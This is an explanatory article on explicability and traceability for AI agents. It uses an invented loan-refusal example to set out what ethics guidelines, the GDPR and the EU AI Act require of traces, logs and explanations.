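# Explicability and traceability in AI: what the principles require and how an agent's reasoning can be explained

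## What are an AI agent, a trace and an explanation?

Explicability is the ethical principle that people should be able to understand how an AI system works (intelligibility) and that someone should answer for the way it works (accountability). Most guidance on AI ethics since 2018 includes this principle in some form. Traceability requires enough records for someone to reconstruct how developers made a system and what it did afterwards.

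Researchers designed most methods of explaining AI for systems that take one input and return one prediction, such as a credit score. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, looking things up and acting as it goes. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) argue that the older methods do not show such a process as a whole.

### How a language model gets its parameters

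Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that produces text one word or word fragment at a time. Developers create the model with deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as learning from examples instead of hand-written instructions. They run huge numbers of examples through layers of simple connected units, or "neurons", and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections. In the first stage, pre-training, the examples are largely text from across the internet, and the model learns to predict the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. For instance, people may compare its answers, and the algorithm adjusts the connections to make the kind they prefer more likely.

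The connection strengths are the model's parameters, and a finished model is essentially a very long list of them. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) explains that developers choose the type of network, the learning algorithm and the data, but not the parameters' final values, and to that extent they do not determine how the model solves a problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of models, makes the same point: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

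In ordinary software, a programmer can write a line of code that refuses a loan whenever debt payments exceed 40% of income, and anyone who can read the code can point to that line as the reason for a refusal. A language model can apply the same rule without any one parameter containing it. Developers can usually look up every parameter's value, but Zednik explains that the parameters interact in such complex ways that someone who knows them all still cannot follow how a given input becomes a given output. Examining neurons instead of single connections is of limited help because a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual hypothesis, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading them over overlapping combinations of neurons.

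Researchers can recover some of what happens between a model's input and output. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the sum roughly and the other to compute its exact last digit, and combined them to get 95. No programmer had put either path there. Even on short prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to make sense of the findings for a prompt of tens of words. This kind of research has advanced since, but Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and they expect it may widen as models grow.

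### From model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To make an agent, developers surround the model with software, called a harness or scaffold, that lets it use tools such as a search engine, a database or a web browser. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models that use tools in a loop. It distinguishes agents, in which the model decides what to do next, from "workflows", in which a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps beforehand.

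The loop starts with an instruction from a person. The harness passes the instruction to the model, together with a description of the available tools. The model writes a reply, which may contain reasoning about the task and a request, in a set format, to use a certain tool with certain inputs. The harness then carries out the request, for example by running a search or querying a database. It adds the result to the text the model has received so far and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

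Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the loop as a formula. Let *g* be the goal, *a* an action, *o* the observation that comes back after it, and *r* the reasoning that the agent wrote down, if any. After *t* steps the history is

*τ*ₜ = (*o*₀, *r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *r*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

and the agent selects its next action according to

*a*ₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | *g*, *τ*ₜ).

Here π is the agent's policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action given the goal and the history, and ~ means that the agent draws its action from those probabilities. Whatever a tool returns can therefore affect every later choice, so a wrong entry at the second step can still matter at the fifth. The same instruction can also lead to different actions on different attempts, and in practice it does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds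 on 75% of its attempts at a task, whose chance of succeeding three times out of three is 0.75³, or about 42%.

### A refused loan

Take an invented case. A lender uses an agent to decide on applications for personal loans. One application comes in, and the agent goes through five steps:

1. It reads the application, in which the applicant gives an income of 3,000 a month.
2. It queries a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's debts. The bureau's record shows debt payments of 1,350 a month.
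3. It retrieves the lender's policy, which is to refuse applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income.
4. It computes the ratio: 1,350 divided by 3,000 is 45%.
5. It writes the refusal.

The bureau's record is out of date and still includes a payment of 300 a month on a loan the applicant has repaid. The true payments are 1,050 a month, or 35% of income, which is below the limit. The agent found the right policy and did the division correctly, but it refused an applicant who met the lender's rule on debt.

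### Runs, traces and development records

Everything the agent did with this application, from the instruction to the finished refusal, makes up one run, and a trace is the record of a run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, include in a trace whatever the agent generates or consumes during the run, including instructions, search queries, documents, tool calls and their results, messages, actions and the final response. OpenAI's developer guide *Trace grading* similarly defines a trace as "the end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls, and reasoning steps". Other authors call a trace a "transcript" or "trajectory". In practice, traces also contain technical data such as times and identifiers for each call. Vineis and colleagues note that the structure and level of detail of traces vary between agents.

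For the loan, the trace would hold the application, the query to the bureau, the bureau's reply, the policy text, the calculation and the letter, each with a timestamp. If the trace also recorded that the agent computed the 45% from the bureau's figure of 1,350, it would contain provenance, which is a record of which items the agent used, which it produced and which were derived from others.

A trace can show much that the end result doesn't, including mistakes the agent made and then corrected. Duan and colleagues collected 1,259 traces of agents working on websites and desktop software and found 1,403 errors, 725 of which the agents corrected without outside help. In one run, an agent that was supposed to enter a departure airport clicked on the browser's address bar by mistake and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake one step later, and within three more steps it had reopened the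 airline's site to resume the search.

A trace records what happened in a run, but that record may not match the state of the world. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by telling the customer that a flight is booked, but the booking exists only if it is in the airline's database. Similarly, the loan trace would show payments of 1,350 because the bureau returned that figure, whether or not it was correct.

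Many traces contain written reasoning, usually called "chain of thought", which is the text of the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. Developers now train models to write these steps because doing so improves the answers on hard problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "a sugar cube", while a model with it considered pencils, coffee beans and candles, checked them against the clues and chose the coffee bean. In the loan run, the model might write before the last step that 45% is above the limit of 40% and that the application therefore fails. That passage is more text from the model, even though it looks like a ready-made reason for the refusal. Wang and colleagues caution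 against treating such text as an observation of the computation that produced the output, and researchers have had to test how closely the text matches that computation.

A trace begins when somebody gives the agent a task. The development record covers the earlier work of making the system, through documents and logs about its data, training, versions, tests and design decisions. For the lender's agent, it might include the version of the language model, the instructions and tools that the lender's engineers added, the results of a trial on old applications, and a note of who set the limit at 40% and when. A lender that buys its language model from another company will probably hold only part of this record. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers are very open about how they build their systems, but the public and policymakers generally know little about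 how companies develop and test the most advanced models.

### Explanations, and who asks for them

An explanation answers the question of why a system produced an output or took an action, and it is always for a particular person with a particular purpose. The trace alone is seldom enough. Vineis and colleagues point out that traces are often too long and complex for people without technical training to read, and their method turns each trace into a step-by-step report and then into a short account in ordinary language. Because people can fail to understand even a clear account, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish the explanation, which is information about the cause of an output, from the "interpretation", which is the understanding a person gains from it.

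Zednik uses a definition from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, on which a system is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik reads these as the steps or states that the person could cite to explain what the system did. A system is therefore opaque only relative to a person, and which elements are relevant depends on what that person has to do. His example is also a bank's system for assessing loans, though one that returns a risk score in a single step. A bank teller has to know the format for entering a date of birth, while a colleague in the back office has to know that a score of 0.794 means high risk. Neither needs to know the parameters. Much of the confusion about explaining AI comes from using the word "explanation" for all of this. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) argues at length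 that developers, users and courts each need different information but all call it an explanation.

Lists of the people who ask for explanations differ in detail. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six roles, including the people whose data was used to train the system. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) uses legal requirements to identify four audiences: those who build and improve a system, those who operate or oversee it, those affected by its decisions, and the regulators, judges or auditors who examine it, usually afterwards. In the loan example, one person can represent each audience.

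| Who asks | What they want to know about the refusal |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Why the lender refused, whether the figures are right, what would lead to a different decision, and whom to contact about a mistake |
| Loan officer | Whether to let the refusal stand or look into it further, and what to tell the applicant |
| Auditor | Whether the refusal complied with the lender's policy and the law, whether the lender treats similar applicants alike, and who is responsible |
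| Developer | Which part of the system led to the refusal, whether other applicants are getting wrong refusals in the same way, and what to change |

These people do not all want the same amount of explanation. Tomsett and colleagues observe that an applicant may want to learn how to improve their risk score, while the lender may worry that applicants who understand the system too well will game it. Explanations also tend to serve applicants least well. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people without AI expertise want to know about automated decisions that could affect them, starts from the observation that current explanations rarely meet the needs of the people directly affected by such decisions.

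People can also move between rows of the table. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports on interviews in which people took the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own. For example, a loan officer on the phone with an angry applicant will want to know whether the bureau's figures are right and, if they are wrong, how many other applicants have received the same letter.

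## What do the ethics guidelines ask for?

In 2017 and 2018, governments, professional bodies and research organisations published lists of ethical principles for AI so quickly that a group of researchers decided to compare them. From that comparison, they derived the two-part principle of explicability. Official bodies have since asked for much the same in guidance for companies, the US military and, as of January 2026, organisations that use agents. These bodies differ on who should receive an explanation and what developers should do when they cannot give one.

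### Six lists and one new principle

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, compared six sets of principles for a European project of the same name. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, then explained how they had chosen the six. Each was at most three years old, dealt with AI's effects on society as a whole and came from a reputable organisation of at least national scope:

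- the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference in January 2017 and the work of the Future of Life Institute
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, from the University of Montreal
- the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long treatise by IEEE, the international association of engineers
- a statement by the European Commission's advisory group on ethics in science and new technologies
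- five principles that a committee of the UK House of Lords proposed for an AI code
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups

The six lists contained 47 principles. Floridi and colleagues found that these overlapped heavily, most clearly when compared with the four principles of bioethics, which doctors and ethicists apply to medical treatment. The four are beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (let people decide for themselves) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). The lists fit these principles well, though not every list covered everything. Five of the six had a principle on privacy, which the researchers counted under non-maleficence, and four explicitly mentioned autonomy.

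All six lists also referred to understanding how AI systems make decisions and holding someone to account for those decisions, which none of the four principles covered. The lists used different names for this theme. The House of Lords committee used "intelligibility", the Asilomar principles "transparency", and IEEE both "transparency" and "accountability". The labels were loose enough that the 2018 paper gives the European advisory group's term as "accountability" and the 2019 paper gives it as "transparency". Floridi and colleagues combined these ideas into a fifth principle, explicability, made up of intelligibility and accountability. They wanted systems to be intelligible both to experts such as engineers and to non-experts such as patients or business customers.

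To explain why they go beyond bioethics, they first ask whether "we" are the patients who receive AI as a treatment or the doctors who prescribe it. They answer that we could be either. A small fraction of humanity designs systems that are changing the lives of almost everyone else, and often only experts can understand how these systems work, if anyone can. In the loan example, the engineers who set up the agent are like the doctor, and the applicant is like the patient.

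Floridi and Cowls then argue that each of the other four principles depends on explicability. For AI to be beneficent and non-maleficent, they say, people must be able to find out what good or harm it is doing. The lender can count its refusals without knowing how the agent works, but it has to see how the agent reached them to discover that some were based on loans the applicants had already repaid.

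The argument about autonomy assumes that people should keep the power to choose which decisions they hand over to machines and to take those decisions back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. To use that power well, they need to know how the AI system would act in their place. A lender that hands over its loan decisions without knowing that the agent accepts every bureau record at face value has made a poorly informed choice.

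Justice depends on both parts of explicability. When something goes badly wrong, people must know whom to hold accountable, and Floridi and Cowls point out that this requires an adequate understanding of why it happened. If the agent misread the bureau's record, the fault lies with the lender or the company that built the agent, but if the record itself was wrong, the bureau is at least partly to blame.

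In all of these arguments, explicability is a means to other ends, which is why some philosophers deny that it is a moral principle in its own right. The comparison itself supports the narrower conclusion that six prominent documents all call for something of this kind. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that all six came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies, and that the framework would benefit from the views of other regions.

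Floridi and colleagues also made proposals based on the principle. They recommended that individuals be able to get a "factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process" when AI systems make socially significant decisions, especially after unwanted consequences. They expected different industries to need different frameworks for this. They also wanted courts to be able to scrutinise algorithmic decisions and people to have a way to obtain redress, which would require clearly assigning responsibility to people or organisations.

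### The European expert group and its fallback

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published a draft of its guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The guidelines name four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The first three closely resemble principles from bioethics, and the fourth is the one Floridi and colleagues had added.

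The group then translated the principles into seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises. Intelligibility, one part of explicability, falls mainly under the transparency requirement, under which developers should explain a system and its decisions in a way that suits the person concerned. Accountability, the other part, is a separate requirement that includes redress and "auditability", meaning that others can assess the system's algorithms, data and design.

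How much explanation the group asks for depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A film recommendation therefore needs much less explanation than a refused loan. The group set no scale or threshold, so each organisation has to judge how serious its own mistakes could be.

The group also accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output or which combination of inputs contributed to it. It called these cases "black boxes" and said that other measures "may be required" for them, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) repeated this guidance the following year.

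The clause is worded as a further demand, though it is easy to read as an exemption. A developer who cannot explain an output may have to do these other things. The clause does not specify whether doing them is enough, or who decides that an explanation is impossible. A company that could explain its system at some expense has an obvious incentive to call it a black box.

How much the fallback would help an applicant depends on the system. The trace of the lender's agent contains the bureau's figure of 1,350, and an applicant who saw the debts behind that figure could immediately point to the repaid loan. If the lender instead used a neural network that turned fifty facts about each applicant into a single score, its records could contain those facts, the model version and the score without showing how the facts led to the score. Whether records can ever replace an explanation is a separate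 dispute.

### A checklist for developers

The group tried to make its guidelines usable with ALTAI, a list of questions that organisations use to assess their own systems. It presented the list on 17 July 2020 after a trial of an earlier version. According to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), more than 350 stakeholders took part in the trial.

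The checklist divides transparency into traceability, explainability and communication about the system's limitations. Under traceability, it asks whether the organisation:

- continuously assesses the quality of the data that goes into the system
- can trace which data the system used for a certain decision
- can trace which model or rules led to the decision
- continuously assesses the quality of the outputs
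- keeps adequate logs of decisions

The High-Level Expert Group on AI introduces these questions as a test of whether developers have documented the system's development, but most of them concern the system in use. The group's glossary covers both development and use, defining traceability as the ability to follow a piece of data through "sampling, labelling, processing and decision making". A lender would need both a development record and traces of the system in use to answer all five questions.

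The lender in the example could probably answer yes to the middle three questions. The trace shows that the agent used the bureau's record and applied the 40% rule, and the lender could check a sample of refusals every month. The first question is harder. The group suggests automated checks for missing values, wrong formats and incorrect data, but a debt of 300 a month that the applicant has already repaid looks like any other debt. The checks could easily miss it unless they compared the record with another source.

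On explainability, the checklist has only two questions: whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it continuously surveys users to find out if they understand them. The second is unusually demanding because the organisation has to check what people understood, not just what it told them. But both questions are about "users", whom the glossary defines as people who use, support or maintain the product. The glossary calls a person whom the system affects a "subject", such as someone whose application for benefits it helps to decide. The loan applicant is a subject, so a lender could answer yes to both questions after explaining the agent's decisions only to its loan officers, even though the text just above the questions requires explanations for those "directly and indirectly affected", so that they can contest decisions.

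Organisations that use such lists may also sort the same concerns differently. Bayerl et al. (2026), in *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*, compared ALTAI with the ethical principles that emerged from discussions with practitioners about particular uses of AI. The concerns were very similar, but practitioners sometimes treated one as part of another rather than as a separate principle, such as transparency as part of avoiding bias. Two organisations that both report addressing transparency may therefore have checked quite different things.

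### What other bodies ask for, and of whom

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, set out its AI principles in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which it adopted in May 2019 and revised in 2023 and 2024. The Recommendation is addressed partly to governments and partly to "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active role in a system's lifecycle, including organisations that only deploy or operate it. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to implement it.

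The principle on transparency and explainability contains two separate demands that matter to the applicant. AI actors should give people plain information about the data, factors or logic behind an output, but only "where feasible and useful". They should also give people harmed by an output the information they need to challenge it. This second demand does not have the same qualification, although everything under the principle has to suit the context and the state of the art. On a natural reading, a lender that could not explain how its model weighed fifty facts would still have to tell the applicant enough to dispute the refusal.

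The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* suggests several forms that an explanation can take, such as describing the main factors in a decision or saying why a similar-looking case had a different outcome. Transparency does not generally extend to publishing source code or proprietary datasets, which may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome and may be trade secrets. The commentary also warns that making a system explainable may mean reducing the number of variables until a person can follow them, which can make the system less accurate, and that the expense may fall hardest on small companies.

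In 2024, the OECD moved traceability into its accountability principle. AI actors should now ensure the traceability of datasets, processes and decisions so that others can analyse a system's outputs and get answers to their inquiries. The European group had put traceability under transparency, next to explanation. The records might be identical in both cases, but records kept for transparency are meant to help people understand the system, while those kept for accountability are meant to help answer questions when something has gone wrong.

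*AI Ethical Principles*, from the US Department of Defense's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), reports that the department adopted five principles for its own use of AI on 24 February 2020, following recommendations from an advisory board. One of the five is that AI should be "traceable". The department used the word in an unusual sense, asking that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes and operational methods", with the help of auditable methods and data sources. In the terms of most guidelines, this is intelligibility for experts. The principle covers only the people who develop and use military AI, not the people they use it on.

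UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a much wider reach. The UN agency's members adopted it in November 2021. ASIL, the American Society of International Law, notes that it addresses all actors in the lifecycle of AI systems as well as member states, which should conduct ethical impact assessments. Its ten principles include "transparency and explainability" and "responsibility and accountability" as separate items, so it too separates the two parts of explicability.

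IEEE's standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021, instead defines levels of transparency separately for each group of stakeholders, such as users or accident investigators. The lender's agent might therefore reach a high level for investigators, who can read the full trace, but a low level for applicants, who receive only a letter.

| Guidance | What it asks for | Of whom | Making or running of a system |
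|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | Plain information on what led to an output, where feasible and useful; information for challenging it; traceability | Everyone with an active role in the lifecycle | Both, from design to retirement |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability | Everyone involved in the lifecycle, and member states | Both, at all stages of the lifecycle |
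| US Department of Defense, "traceable" principle (2020) | Appropriate understanding among relevant personnel; auditable methods and data sources | The department itself | Both, through development processes and operational methods |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | A level of transparency for each stakeholder group | Those who design autonomous systems | Chiefly the running, with design documents as support |

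Nearly all of this guidance covers both building and running systems, but it barely specifies how detailed the records should be. The terms "appropriate" and "consistent with the state of the art" can justify either a full trace of every run or a one-line log entry. Organisations will have to look to the law for the minimum they must do.

### Guidance written for agents

These documents mostly deal with a system's outputs, but an agent's intermediate actions can do harm before anyone asks for an explanation. On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched a framework specifically for agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), describes it as the first of its kind in the world. The new framework builds on a more general AI framework from 2020.

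Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans "meaningfully accountable", putting technical controls in place, and enabling end users to act responsibly. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* adds that organisations should limit an agent's powers, make people accountable at critical points, apply controls throughout the agent's lifecycle, and be transparent with end users and train them.

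Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework applies whether they built the agents or use someone else's. A lender therefore could not excuse wrongly refusing a loan by saying it had bought the agent from another company.

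The main addition to the older guidelines is attention to what an agent is able to do. Explanation is not one of the four headings, and transparency appears mainly as something end users need. Accountability is much more prominent, and it is tied to particular moments in an agent's work as well as to the organisation as a whole.

A lender that followed this advice might let its agent draft refusals but have a loan officer approve each one before it goes out. The officer would then be answerable for the decision and would need more than the agent's conclusion that 45% is above the limit, since that alone would only let them check the division. If the screen also showed the bureau's list of debts, the officer could ask the applicant whether the loan at 300 a month was still running.

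## What does the law require?

In the European Union, two laws make parts of explicability a legal duty. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to an explanation when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. The AI Act of 2024 requires companies to document how they build certain systems, log what the systems do and explain decisions that rely on them. Most of its duties for a system like the lender's agent don't start until December 2027, so for now a refused applicant relies mainly on the GDPR.

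### A phone contract for €10 a month

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people see the personal data that an organisation holds about them. If the organisation uses that data to make a decision by computer alone, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Only the preamble, which is not binding, mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision", and lawyers argued for years about whether such a right existed.

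In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The firm challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to tell her anything more because the information was a trade secret.

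The firm had told CK nothing about its method except that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The firm sent her nothing further, yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had met its obligation. CK challenged that decision in court.

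The information that CK received also showed her to have very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The second Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what she would need to know. This included the data about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the firm's account.

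The Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. The Court reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision to make full use of their right to state their view on it and contest it. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. If CK's real assessment differed from the one she was shown, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the real one.

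The Court held that neither a complex formula like the expert's nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. It also held that complex calculations do not excuse a controller from the duty to explain. It suggested that for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

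By this standard, the lender in the loan example could not simply send the applicant the full trace. A few sentences would probably be enough. The lender could explain that the credit bureau reported debt payments of 1,350 a month, which is 45% of the applicant's income, that the lender's limit is 40%, and that payments of 1,200 or less would have met it. The applicant, who pays 1,050, would see at once that the reported figure was wrong. The applicant could also use the general right of access in Article 15 to ask which debts were behind the figure, and then have the mistake corrected.

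The ruling is harder to apply to the neural network that turns fifty facts into one score. For such systems, the European expert group had recommended traceability and other measures in place of an explanation, but the GDPR still requires the lender to give the applicant one. The lender could change one fact at a time, run the network again and report which changes would have reversed the refusal. But fifty facts can change in a great many combinations, and the Court gave no rule for choosing which to report.

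### Who decides what is a trade secret?

The GDPR's preamble says that access to data should not harm trade secrets, but that protecting them should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". The Court of Justice ruled that a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

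Austria had a law that generally denied people access if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a law, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. The controller cannot weigh them on its own either. Conflicts should also be rarer than companies fear, since a short explanation of the kind the Court described will often reveal little of the formula.

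A person who faces a claim of secrecy may still have to wait a long time. An Austrian court sided with CK in 2019, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the ruling does not decide her dispute, which is left to the Austrian court.

The right also has a large gap because it covers only decisions that a computer makes alone. The Court narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender's choice to offer a contract depends heavily on it. However, in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) report a widespread view that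 the GDPR's rule does not cover cases that a human genuinely reviews. A lender that has a loan officer check each refusal, as good practice suggests, might therefore not owe the applicant this explanation.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act draws on the ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group, and most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Annex III lists other high-risk systems by use. It includes systems that assess whether individuals are creditworthy, except those for detecting fraud, so it would cover the lender's agent.

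The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer uses it. A lender that built its own agent around another company's language model would be both, while one that bought a finished agent would normally be only the deployer.

**Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV).** The provider must document the system before it goes on the market or into service and keep the documents up to date. Annex IV requires, among other things:

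- a description of the system's general logic and of the main design choices, with the reasons for them
- information about the training data, including its origin
- the methods and results of testing, with dated and signed reports
- the changes the provider makes over the system's lifetime

This is a development record. For the lender's agent, it should show why the agent refuses everyone above 40% and how the agent performed in the trial on old applications. It is meant for the authorities and the bodies that assess compliance, so this article gives the applicant no right to see it.

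A lender that buys its language model needs the supplier's help to complete this record. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), widely known as the AI omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. Under the Act's revised Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The omnibus also lets small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, submit the technical documentation on a simplified form.

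**Automatic logs (Article 12).** High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Article 12* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and let deployers monitor its operation.

The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A credit system needs a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the provider decides whether to log the bureau's reply or just the final ratio of 45%. There is a strong case for logging the reply, because without it the lender could not discover from its logs that out-of-date bureau records were causing wrong refusals.

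**Information for deployers (Article 13).** The provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover several topics, including accuracy, known risks, human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. They must also describe any features that help explain the system's output. A loan officer using a bought agent should therefore be able to learn from the instructions that the agent accepts the bureau's figures without checking them.

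**Keeping the logs (Articles 19 and 26(6)).** Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions that have to keep records under EU financial law must keep the logs as part of those records. For a lender outside those rules, six months could be too short. An applicant might find out about the repaid loan only when a second lender refuses them a year later, and by then the first lender may have deleted the logs.

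**An explanation from the deployer (Article 86).** Only this article gives the applicant a direct right. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* says people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

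Wendehorst and Dorffner describe this as the Act's only individual right in the strict sense. The European Parliament added it late in the negotiations, and it was in neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position. They say lawmakers deliberately made it broader than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. In their view, it covers in principle any use of a high-risk system that could substantially influence the outcome, even when a person makes the final decision. They also argue that a deployer cannot avoid the duty by claiming it used a high-risk system only for a minor task.

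The applicant could therefore demand an explanation even if a loan officer had approved the refusal. The lender would have to say that the agent looked up the debts, calculated the ratio and drafted the letter, and that the officer approved it. It would also have to give the main elements of the decision, here the figure of 1,350 and the limit of 40%.

A lender's duty to explain is less clear if the main element of its decision was a score from the network with fifty inputs. Article 86 does not expressly require an explanation of how the system reached its output. But the Act's preamble says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and a bare score would hardly do that.

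| Duty | Who has it | What it concerns | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Making | Reasons for the design, origin of the data, results of the trial |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider | Running | Ability to log events such as the bureau query and the calculation |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Making and running | Instructions that tell the loan officer about the agent's limits |
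| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer | Running | Logs kept for at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Individual decision | The agent's part in the refusal, and the main reasons for it |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller | Individual decision | How the lender used the applicant's data to reach the refusal, if no human genuinely reviewed it |

### When do the duties start?

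The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them less than a month beforehand because the technical standards companies need for compliance and the national supervisory authorities were behind schedule. The omnibus that postponed the duties came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties in Articles 11, 12, 13, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including those for credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

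Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to systems already in use before those dates only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private lender that started using its agent in 2026 could stay outside the rules after December 2027 as long as it did not change the design significantly. That may be difficult with an agent, because replacing the underlying language model with a newer one could well count as a significant change.

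The date from which Article 86 applies is uncertain. The omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, provisions without their own date apply from 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, people have had this right since that date.

Older guidance also gives that date, including a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. When they were written, the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on the same day, so it made no difference whether Article 86 could work without them.

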